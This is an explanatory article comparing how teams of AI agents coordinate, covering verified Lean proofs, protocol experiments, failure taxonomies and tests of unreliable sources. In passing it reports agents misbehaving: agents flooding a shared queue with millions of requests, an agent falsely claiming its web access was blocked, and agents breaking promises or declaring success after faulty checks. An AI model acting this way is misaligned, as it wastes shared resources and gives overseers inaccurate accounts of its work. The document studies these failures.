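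Lean, the programming language the agents used to write the proof, provides such checking. A small program called the kernel verifies every step, and an author can mark a missing proof with a placeholder. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that, even with this checking, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that organizes the work as a graph of statements.

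*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where agents divide proofs into smaller tasks. Each theorem has an exact statement that nobody can edit after publication. An agent can prove the theorem outright or submit a proof that relies on other statements, including unproved ones. The unproved statements become tasks that any agent can take on. Once agents have proved them all, the platform automatically marks the original theorem as proved.

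A proof of this kind, like a method in a task network, replaces one task with several smaller ones. Unlike a method, the proof is verified by Lean before any agent works on the smaller statements, which guarantees that proving them will be enough.

When agents break a proof into smaller statements, they don't know that those statements are true, and a false one can't be proved. Prove2Me therefore accepts disproofs as well as proofs. In one project, an agent based its proof on a statement that a second agent then showed to be false. The first agent added a missing condition, and the corrected statement completed that branch of the proof.

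In the Fermat project, agents chose their next tasks from the graph. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, only occasionally suggested priorities, such as finishing a particular theorem soon. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma. Before anyone had spent time on a proof, another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about.

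The agents were poor at estimating how long subtasks would take. One expected a lemma to take a few days, but it turned out to depend on a theorem already estimated to take months. Another step was expected to take weeks and took two hours and sixteen minutes. Because agents picked up new tasks whenever they were free instead of following a fixed schedule, a bad estimate didn't leave others waiting.

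Anthropic later repeated the exercise without Prove2Me. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers with a list of 60 statements to prove, ending with Fermat's theorem. The lead was told to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were told to ask the lead if a task was unclear. They claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a common database, so the team combined a hierarchy with a shared store.

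Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, took on an even longer proof. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the initial blueprint they gave the agents, which contained 108 milestones and drew on 139 papers and books. A Chinese news article, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), adds that the team split the work further into about 380 tasks.

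| | Fermat, first proof | Fermat, second proof | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 | dozens |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 1.9 million | 43.1 million |
| Who divided the work | the agents, in a shared graph | a lead agent, starting from 60 statements | staff, in a blueprint for the agents |
| Human direction | occasional priorities | none during the run | throughout |

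The second Fermat proof also used a third as many output tokens as the first, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the larger team, because the 1,000 agents ran on a newer model and began with the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the first proof. The number of agents is a poor guide to output. Chen and colleagues list a project in which six agents wrote 151,000 lines of Lean in 13 days, and an earlier one in which 30,000 centrally managed agents wrote 130,000 lines in seven days. They note that stronger models may explain much of the difference.

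All these teams also had a known proof to follow. Generations of mathematicians had already worked out which lemmas lead to Fermat's theorem, and that is often the hardest part of dividing the work. But Cureton and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for one of the main steps of the classification, and the team had to prove that step another way.

### Why proofs are easy to delegate

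A formal statement settles in advance how the parts fit together. Two agents that use the same Lean statement can't disagree about what it means, whereas the shop's agents can misunderstand each other about cents. Lean also rejects a proof of any other statement. Anthropic still recompiled all 29,511 theorems, built them as a single project and ran two outside checking programs on the result, rather than rely on Prove2Me's separate checks of each theorem.

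Fixed statements also let agents work in any order. An agent can use a lemma before anyone has proved it, whereas the refunds agent can't look up old payments until the records agent has moved them. This matters because chains of dependencies in mathematics are long, and extra agents couldn't speed up work on a chain if every proof had to wait for the one below it. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes FormaTheoria, a separate project on the classification of finite simple groups, whose longest chain had 458 levels. FormaTheoria ran independent tasks in parallel but made changes with wide effects one at a time, which was 4.2 times as fast as doing everything in sequence.

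When a reliable checker tests each result, most failures waste tokens instead of introducing errors. An agent that proves a certain kind of lemma on a quarter of its attempts needs four tries on average and has a 99.7% chance of succeeding within 20. The failed attempts don't make the final proof any less certain. Because the checker tests every proof, people can also accept proofs from agents they don't trust.

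A clear measure of progress seems to help teams in other fields too. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* that agents sharing a directory did much better than independent agents on several hard problems, but that independent agents may do better when there is no clear measure of progress.

Lean can't check whether a statement means what people intended. A statement that is missing a condition, or is true for trivial reasons, can still have a valid proof. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics. On Prove2Me, people therefore review the main goal, the definitions and the milestones, while agents can add other lemmas freely. A mistake in one of those lemmas can waste effort but can't make the final theorem false.

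To help with the review, a separate agent reads only the Lean code and translates it back into ordinary mathematics, which the reviewer compares with the original source. The same technique would suit the shop, where an agent that has never seen the owner's request could read the checkout agent's brief and describe the result it would produce. The owner might then notice that the description doesn't mention foreign cards.

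Lean also doesn't check whether a proof is well organized. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess the first Fermat proof, Claude reported that about two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files were word-for-word repeats from other files. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. Agents had proved each theorem in isolation, which made the work easy to delegate but left nobody responsible for the whole. This isn't inevitable. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a later project of about 16 million lines as a single library that others can reuse.

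Software falls between mathematics and the kinds of work that nobody can check automatically. Tests can catch many errors, but passing them doesn't prove that a program is correct. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. They produced 100,000 lines for about $20,000. The agents made good progress while they had hundreds of separate tests to work on, but got stuck on compiling Linux, which was one enormous test. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the Linux files with an existing compiler and only a random selection with the new one. If the result failed, the fault had to be in that selection, so each agent could look for a different bug.

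## Experiments comparing the protocols

The four protocol families differ in what agents must know, how many messages they exchange and what happens when an agent fails. The table compares them for a group of *n* agents.

| | What each agent must know | Messages as the group grows | Speed | If an agent is lost | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Traces** | Where the store is and how to read it | None sent directly | Little waiting, except for locks | The others carry on once its claims expire | Outdated traces, and parts that don't fit |
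| **Negotiation** | Its own costs and preferences | About *n* per auction, or up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs bargaining | Agents wait for bids or offers | A manager can announce the task again | Inaccurate or dishonest bids |
| **Modelling others** | The others' goals, beliefs and habits | None needed, but up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to keep track of | Fast if the predictions are right | The others may wait for an agent that has gone | Conventions that only one side assumes |
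| **Delegation** | Its brief (the orchestrator needs the whole goal) | *n* reports to the orchestrator | Parallel, but the slowest part sets the pace | A subagent is easy to replace, the orchestrator isn't | Purposes and limits missing from briefs |

With 256 agents, that means 256 reports to an orchestrator or 32,640 pairs.

Most of the experiments below compare an orchestrator with a group of equals, who may use traces, discussion and prediction all at once. None of the experiments compares the four families directly, so a developer can learn more from them about central control than about, say, how auctions compare with shared files.

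### One agent and four kinds of team

The broadest comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, who tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. Their nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each attempted the tasks in five arrangements:

- a single agent;
- independent agents, whose answers the system joined together without comparing them;
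- a centralized team, in which an orchestrator directed three subagents for up to five rounds;
- a decentralized team of three agents that debated for three rounds;
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct messages between subagents.

Every arrangement had the same tools, task prompts and total number of steps, so a single agent could take more steps than any one member of a team. The table gives the share of tasks that single agents solved and the relative change for three kinds of team.

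| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | −6.5% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

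Centralized teams solved 63.1% of the financial tasks (the 80.8% gain), and independent agents solved 17.0% of the crafting tasks (the 70.0% loss). Averaged over all six benchmarks, coordination made almost no difference. Single agents solved 46.6% of tasks, centralized teams 46.3% and decentralized teams 47.7%.

The agents' logs suggest why the two extremes differ. A single agent took three turns to craft a wall in Minecraft. It looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the item. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs didn't need separate agents, since looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings and examined operations, without waiting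 for each other's results.

Centralized teams solved almost as many tasks as single agents but had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens. The total number of tokens therefore can't have been matched, although Kim and colleagues describe the computation as matched. Centralized teams also took about 28 turns per task, compared with 7 for a single agent. Hybrid teams took 44 turns and did slightly worse than centralized teams, so adding direct messages between agents to a team with an orchestrator brought no overall benefit.

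In a smaller test on web research, centralized teams mixed strong and weak models from the same company. For all three companies, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents did better than the reverse, by 2 to 5 percentage points. These differences are too small to be conclusive, but they don't support reserving the best model for the orchestrator.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to their results and concluded that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. This is plausible because a better agent leaves fewer failures for a team to correct, but the team still has to coordinate. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, finding that more layers or agents add little once a hierarchy is near its saturation point.

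Kim and colleagues tested the 45% threshold by using it to predict whether the best of the four team structures would beat a single agent in 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The prediction was right in 15, but each combination had only 20 tasks. The exact figure is also uncertain, because it comes from dividing one coefficient in the equation, 0.040, by another, 0.236. The first has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so it could easily be zero. The second, which measures how the benefit of extra agents shrinks, is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for the data coming from only six benchmarks.

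The paper nevertheless calls saturation its most robust finding. But the coefficient that remains significant in that stricter analysis shows that configurations tend to score higher on tasks where single agents also score higher, which is a different result. The averages in the table don't follow the threshold closely either. Centralized and decentralized teams did worse than single agents on the command-line tasks, where single agents scored below 45%, and decentralized teams did slightly better on the office tasks, where single agents scored well above 45%.

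Chance can also produce a false threshold. Suppose an agent and a team would each solve half of all tasks in the long run. If the agent happens to solve 12 of 20, the team will probably look worse, and if it happens to solve 8, the team will probably look better. Teams then appear to help weak agents and hinder strong ones, although the agent and the team are equally good. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) avoided this problem by measuring each model's ability on one set of tasks and the team's gain on another.

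They tested the threshold in simulated conversations with customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. One agent talked to the customer and gave orders, another used the database, and a third advised on company policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations that passed the basic technical checks, and about the same in the other. In the main analysis, it scored 28 percentage points lower on average. In the two combinations where single agents scored clearly below 45%, which should have favoured the team, it lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and then it used 5.5 times as many tokens.

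But this team had a serious defect. The orchestrator never saw the definitions of the database tools, and 13% of its orders to change the database named a tool that didn't exist. The database agent carried out only a quarter of the orders exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix, and in a short trial the agent carried out 13 of 18 orders exactly, but they didn't repeat the experiment with it. The results therefore show that teamwork doesn't always help when a single agent is weak, though a team with a better-informed orchestrator might still have done well.

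### What the other headline figures mean

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They are not ratios of failure rates, since single agents failed 53.4% of tasks and independent agents failed 63.0%, about 1.2 times as many. The order of the two structures is sensible, because an orchestrator can catch a subagent's mistake before passing it on. But error amplification did not significantly predict success once the equation included the other measures of coordination.

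The equation accounted for about 37% of the variation in results on configurations left out of the fitting (R² = 0.373). A simpler version that used only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounted for 36% (R² = 0.360), so detailed measures of how the agents coordinated added very little.

The equation was much better at ranking the five structures than at predicting their scores. It identified the best structure for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a rule based on capability alone. This is possible because a benchmark can be harder or easier than the equation predicts without changing which structure does best.

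But the held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks, so the equation had already drawn on results from those tasks. Kim and colleagues then applied it to three newer models on the web-research benchmark. It ranked the hybrid structure first every time, but a centralized or decentralized team always did better. A developer whose work closely resembles one of the six benchmarks could use the ranking as a starting point. For any other work, a small trial would be more informative than the equation.

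### A fixed order compared with a coordinator

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) compared teams of 4 to 256 agents with one another in about 25,000 runs. The tasks were invented business problems, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. Dochkina tested eight protocols and reports four in detail. A language model scored the results.

| Protocol | How it works | Calls to the model for *N* agents | Score, 8 agents (GPT-4.1-mini) | Score, 16 agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
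|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles and the others work in parallel | *N* + 1 | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | Agents work in a fixed order, read all the earlier work and choose their own roles | *N* | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | Agents announce the roles they intend to take, then decide | 2*N* | 0.510 | not reported |
| Shared | Agents choose at the same time, using a record of roles in earlier tasks | *N* | 0.503 | not reported |

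The sequential protocol also beat the coordinator with DeepSeek v3.2 (0.829 to 0.738) and GLM-5 (0.800 to 0.713). Dochkina attributes this to agents learning most from work that others have already finished. Announced intentions may change, old records may not fit the current task, and a coordinator's plan depends on one agent's judgement. Agents in the sequential protocol could also decline to contribute if they had nothing useful to add.

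The comparison changes two things at once. Agents in the sequential protocol chose their own roles and saw one another's finished work, which the coordinator's agents couldn't do because they worked in parallel. A coordinator that assigned roles to agents working in sequence might have scored just as well, so the experiment doesn't establish that hierarchy itself caused the lower score. None of the reported comparisons includes a single agent, so the score of 0.875 doesn't show that sixteen agents did better than one would have.

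Working in sequence is also slow. If each agent takes 30 seconds, sixteen agents take eight minutes, while a coordinator and its parallel workers take one minute. With 256 agents, the sequential protocol would take more than two hours.

Freedom to choose roles didn't help every model. In a separate test with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 with free choice and 0.574 with fixed roles, but GLM-5 scored 0.519 with free choice and 0.574 with fixed roles. Dochkina concludes that models below some level of ability need a fixed structure. This conclusion rests mainly on GLM-5, which did better in the sequential protocol than under a coordinator, so weaker models may need a fixed order more than assigned roles.

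Larger groups performed about as well as smaller ones. On the simplest tasks, 64 agents scored 0.964, which left little room for improvement, and 256 agents scored 0.967, with about 45% of them doing nothing. When Dochkina removed an agent from a group of 32, even the best-connected one, quality recovered within one iteration.

A language model assigned all these scores. It rated each answer from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and practicality, and the score is the total divided by 16. The sequential protocol's 0.875 is 14 points out of 16, and the coordinator's 0.767 is about 12.3. No human graded a sample for comparison, and nobody could test whether a migration plan would have worked.

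Dochkina warns that judges may prefer longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found this preference in most of the models it tested, although GPT-4o, one of Dochkina's two judges, marked down padding. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias among 21 judges on one set of comparisons. But on harder questions, it found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had an average kappa of only 0.467, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a choice between two equally likely answers, that corresponds to being right about 73% of the time.

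Random mistakes by the judge would mostly average out over the 120 tasks per model and can't easily explain why three models showed the same difference, but a consistent bias in its scoring could. For example, agents that read all the earlier work can produce a more unified text than agents working separately, and the judge might score that text higher even if the advice were no better. The result is good evidence that GPT-5.4 rates the sequential protocol's answers higher, but weaker evidence that the protocol produces better plans.

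### A search for software flaws

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment whose results were easier to check. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and identical instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular parts of the code.

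Running on Claude Mythos Preview, the group with the forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. The independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about 310,000 per flaw.

Most of this advantage may have come from where the agents looked. Anthropic had told the independent agents to concentrate on each project's core directories. The group could search anywhere and found roughly half its flaws outside those directories. Within the core directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. Anthropic didn't test agents that could search anywhere but had no forum, so the experiment can't separate the value of communication from the value of choosing where to search.

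The forum probably helped. Agents in the group built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. They kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, so they hadn't begun to run out of flaws to find or to hinder one another.

The group found 266 flaws, including 12 of the 21 that the independent agents found. Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary, but running the independent agents as well added just 9 flaws to the group's list. The independent agents missed 254 of the flaws the group found, many of them in places those agents weren't supposed to look.

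### Between central control and none

In the study by Peng and colleagues, settings between full central control and full decentralization beat both extremes in five of six cases. Every setting used the same five agents, running on one Qwen model. In the intermediate settings, a coordinator split each question into pieces. Each piece then went at random either to a centralized system, where one agent planned and reviewed the work, or to a decentralized one, where agents could do a piece themselves, split it again or pass it on. At the extremes, the whole question went straight to one of the two systems.

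This difference in preparation makes the advantage hard to interpret. In the table's third column, practically every piece of the question went to the centralized system, so the main difference from the second column is that the coordinator split the question first.

| Benchmark | Centralized, whole question | Centralized, question split | Best intermediate setting | Decentralized, whole question |
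|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 21.7% | 75.0% | 88.7% | 95.3% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 61.9% | 60.0% | 66.7% | 48.1% |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 66.2% | 82.4% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| Graduate-level questions (R-Bench-T) | 55.8% | 63.3% | 73.0% | 55.4% |
| Financial reasoning (SMFR) | 24.3% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 4.2% |

On four of the five benchmarks, splitting the question accounts for much of the improvement over full central control. On the financial benchmark, it accounts for all of it. The best setting for the exam questions sent every piece to the decentralized system, so it didn't mix the two systems either. Peng and colleagues therefore don't claim that mixing causes the gains. However, the decentralized system did better on the reasoning puzzles when it received them whole rather than split.

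Accuracy also varied more between repeated runs when the coordinator handed over larger pieces of work, which left more decisions to the agents that received them. A developer who needs predictable results may therefore prefer smaller pieces, even where larger ones sometimes score higher.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Teams appear to perform very well in Anthropic's search, give no benefit on average in Kim and colleagues' benchmarks, and make results worse in Yang and Shi's conversations. Much of the disagreement comes from what the experimenters held constant. Kim and colleagues report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, whereas Anthropic's group used about 600,000 tokens per agent. Every message takes tokens away from the task when the budget is small, while work that uses a large budget may no longer fit in a single agent's context.

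Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason for this. Processing information can't add to what it reveals about the answer, so an agent that could use all the source material perfectly would gain nothing from a subagent's summary of it. Their experiments on questions that require several linked facts agreed with the theory, as single agents matched or beat teams that used the same number of reasoning tokens. The theory also predicts that teams should catch up when a single agent can't make good use of a long context, or when the team may use more tokens. Both conditions probably applied to the search through 15 software projects.

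A fair comparison should let a single model spend more if a team is allowed to. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems that design teams automatically with one model that answered each question five times, taking the majority answer. The single model's majority answer was usually more accurate, and the teams cost up to ten times as much.

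The five independent attempts worked well, although independent agents did poorly in Kim and colleagues' study, because a majority vote can discard a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues' system joined the answers together without comparing them. Independent work is a reasonable choice when there is a good way to select among the results, such as a vote, a test suite or the computer-checked proofs that let large teams work on Fermat's theorem.

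A stronger model leaves less for a team to improve, which is the idea behind the 45% threshold, but it also coordinates better. In Jwalapuram and colleagues' experiments, automatically designed teams brought significant gains only when the two strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked on very hard mathematics. In Anthropic's flaw search, the same arrangement of agents found 266 flaws with Mythos Preview and 41 with Opus 4.8. Newer models also merged far more of their work in Anthropic's game-building test. Teams therefore seem most promising when the model is strong and the task is still too hard for one agent.

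Finally, a team's design has to suit the task, and even a task that divides well has to be divided along the right lines. Jwalapuram and colleagues created the financial benchmark that Peng and colleagues later used, and designed its questions to divide naturally by investor. The automatically designed teams still did worse than voting. An expert-designed team, in which an ordinary program gave each investor's figures to separate agents and compared the results, generally did better than both, except with the older GPT-4o. On questions from the same benchmark, Peng and colleagues' decentralized agents got only 4.2% right.

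The online shop is a less promising case because its parts have to fit together. In similar programming tasks tested by Mediratta and colleagues, one agent succeeded more often than two. The shop's developer should start with one agent and add others only for work the first can't finish, or for parts that can be checked separately.

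## Failures in teams that share a goal

A team can fail even when its agents share a goal and their instructions don't conflict. Some of these failures are mistakes that a lone agent could also make, but others only happen in groups, such as when 30 copies of a model all make the same bad choice at the same time.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, the list of failures that later studies reuse most often. The list is based on seven multi-agent systems working on more than 200 tasks. The systems included ChatDev and MetaGPT, which imitate software companies, and mostly ran on GPT-4o or models of similar age.

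Six experts read traces, the logs of what the agents wrote and did, and sorted the problems they saw into types. To test the definitions, three people labelled the same 15 traces and reached a kappa of 0.88, which is close to perfect agreement. The frequencies, however, come from labels assigned by OpenAI's o1 model, whose kappa with human labels was 0.77. Cemri and colleagues later revised the frequencies, and the table gives both sets. Each figure is a share of all recorded failures, so a run with three failures counts three times.

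| Group | Failure | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System design** | Disobeying the task | 11.0% | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the assigned role | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| | Repeating steps | 17.1% | 15.7% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 9.8% | 12.4% |
| **Between agents** | Restarting the conversation | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 11.7% | 6.8% |
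| | Drifting off the task | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| **Verification** | Stopping too early | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| | Checking wrongly | 6.7% | 9.1% |

More than four in ten failures fall in the system-design group, which suggests that better designs should help. Two redesigns of ChatDev raised its success rate by 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points. These gains amount to three and five more successes on a set of 32 programming tasks, and ChatDev still failed most of the tasks.

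*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied the list to newer models, labelling 310 attempts to diagnose faults in computer systems. Failed runs averaged 2.6 kinds of failure with Gemini 3 Flash, 4.7 with Kimi K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. Each run had a single agent with tools, so the study doesn't repeat the original one on current teams. But these lone agents also drifted off the task, failed to ask for clarification and acted against their own reasoning, which shows that the "between agents" group is misnamed.

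Some failures on the list do little harm. More than 90% of Kimi's successful runs included repeated steps, partly because an agent may have to query a service several times to see whether a repair has worked. Incorrect checking is a better sign that a run has failed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports it in 66% of Gemini's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. If half of all runs failed, a run with this fault would have about an 83% chance of being a failure (0.66 / (0.66 + 0.14)). Sebin and colleagues recommend requiring outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, before any agent can declare success. The best support for this comes from the large mathematics projects, where Lean checked every proof.

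All these frequencies depend on who assigns the labels. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several models the same definitions and the same runs, and the models assigned different causes to the failures. The right list of failure types also depends on the kind of task. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, had a program draw up separate lists for six kinds of task, and two lists shared on average 14% of their combined entries. A general list is still useful. One programming agent solved 60% of a set of tasks when it reviewed its work in free text, 68% when it used MAST, a general list, and 70% when it used a list made for it.

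MAST is a poor guide to teams whose members must agree on things as they go. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input make up less than 3% of the failures in the table. But when Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by pairs of programming agents, they found that in 42% one agent had clearly announced its plans and the other acted as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in the remaining 26% communication broke down, for example because a question went unanswered. Much of the difference is probably because these agents worked as equals on separate copies of the code, whereas systems like ChatDev have fixed roles and a fixed order of work.

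On 46 of these tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents working as equals to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Planning early helped somewhat. Pairs made conflicting edits in 29.4% of runs when the first message contained a plan and in 51.5% when it didn't, and the difference held at nearly every level of difficulty. But a plan that settles who edits which lines can still leave out the values that both pieces of code must use.

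Good advice doesn't help an agent that ignores it. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), an agent could get advice from a stronger model. If an outside rule determined when the agent asked for advice, ignoring that advice became a common cause of failure.

### Copies that choose alike

Copies of one model with similar contexts often try the same thing when they face the same problem, whereas people usually try different things. For example, 18 agents chose the same branch name. Anthropic also describes a fiction workshop with no set subject, in which several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects then ran into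 similar failures.

Unlike identical stories, identical demands on a limited resource cause harm. In one experiment, agents had to get jobs through a queue of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon started background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the queue accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. Frequent requests help an agent whose rivals make few, but they give no advantage when every agent makes them.

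Randomized retries are the standard remedy for this in computer networks. Suppose 30 agents are waiting for a queue that can take one request per second, and requests sent in the same second all fail. If every agent asks every second, none ever gets through. If each asks with probability 1/30 in any second, the chance that exactly one asks is (29/30)²⁹, or about 37%, so an agent gets through every 2.7 seconds on average. An ordinary program should draw the random numbers, because copies of a model that try to pick a random delay may all pick the same one. The queue should also limit the requests it takes from each agent, so that no agent can gain by asking more often than its share.

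Staggering the agents' starts could help with the branch-name problem. If the 30 agents had started ten seconds apart, the last would have begun less than five minutes after the first, and most of them could have seen that the name was taken. Dochkina's comparison of protocols indirectly supports this approach, because agents that worked in order and read all the earlier work scored higher than agents that worked in parallel. However, agents that start later might copy what they read, and their work would then be alike for a different reason.

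Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, and says the forum's success would depend on the model and its instructions. The agents that built ray tracers and compilers could already communicate, but communicating didn't make their projects more varied.

Checking also works less well when the agents are alike. Suppose a checker misses 20% of the faults in the shop's code. If ten checkers made their mistakes independently, all ten would miss a given fault with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If their mistakes are perfectly correlated, they all miss the same faults, and the chance that a fault gets through is still 20%, the same as with one checker.

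Real copies probably fall in between. Suppose every copy misses the same 10% of faults, and each independently misses one in nine of the rest. One checker then misses 20% again (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9). Two checkers together miss 11.1% and three miss 10.1%, but ten still miss 10.0%.

A similar limit applies when a team averages its members' estimates. If every pair of estimates has correlation ρ, then *n* of them are worth

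*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With ρ = 1, ten are worth one. With ρ = 0.5 ten are worth 1.8, and no number of them can be worth more than two.

This is the argument for mixing models, since a checker with different blind spots could catch faults that every copy misses. The benefit depends on how much the blind spots differ, and models with similar training data may share many of them. Mixing also hurts performance when agents need to understand each other without discussion. In Hayler and colleagues' game with the cat and the dog, programs written by different models scored worse together than programs written separately by the same model. It therefore makes more sense to use a different model to check finished work than to mix models among agents that rely on unstated conventions.

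### One liar among four scouts

Anthropic tested whether an agent can work out that a source is unreliable. A listener agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't observe. Its only information came from four scripted scouts, who each reported on part of that world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so the lies would eventually contradict what other scouts reported.

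Suppose one route has a speed of 52, and four scouts report speeds of 60, 58, 62 and 20 for the other. The average is 50, so a listener that trusts every scout picks the slower route. A listener that drops the report of 20 gets an average of 60 and picks the faster route. If only two scouts had reported, say 60 and 20, the listener could not tell which was wrong. Anthropic's benchmark for a good listener therefore excluded a scout only after two others had contradicted it.

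As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept making about 85% of its routing decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the benchmark.

The scouts were scripts that couldn't answer questions, so the test measured how well a listener compares reports, not whether it would check one. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organizations, sometimes with a shared goal. The models included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The study found no case in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. One agent reported that it couldn't reach the web because its browser tool was off, although it could have used the command line. When a team accepts such a claim, none of its agents tries the task again.

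In these runs, agents' claims were checked only where the protocol enforced it, for example when a program compared two results and stopped if they differed. Automated tagging may have missed some exceptions, but the pattern is clear enough to guide system design.

### Facts that nobody mentions

A group can also choose wrongly even when every message its members send is true. In a hidden-profile task, which psychologists introduced in 1985, the facts that every member knows point to a wrong answer. Each member also knows a fact that no other member does, and these facts together reveal the right answer.

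*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives the example of four agents choosing a place of refuge. All four know that West City is across a bridge, East Town is through a tunnel, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a huge fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the agents should take the driveway to North Hill, which looked like the worst choice at first.

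In Anthropic's version, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates, in 400 episodes per model. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on other models did so 17 to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly 100% of the time, so the decision itself was easy.

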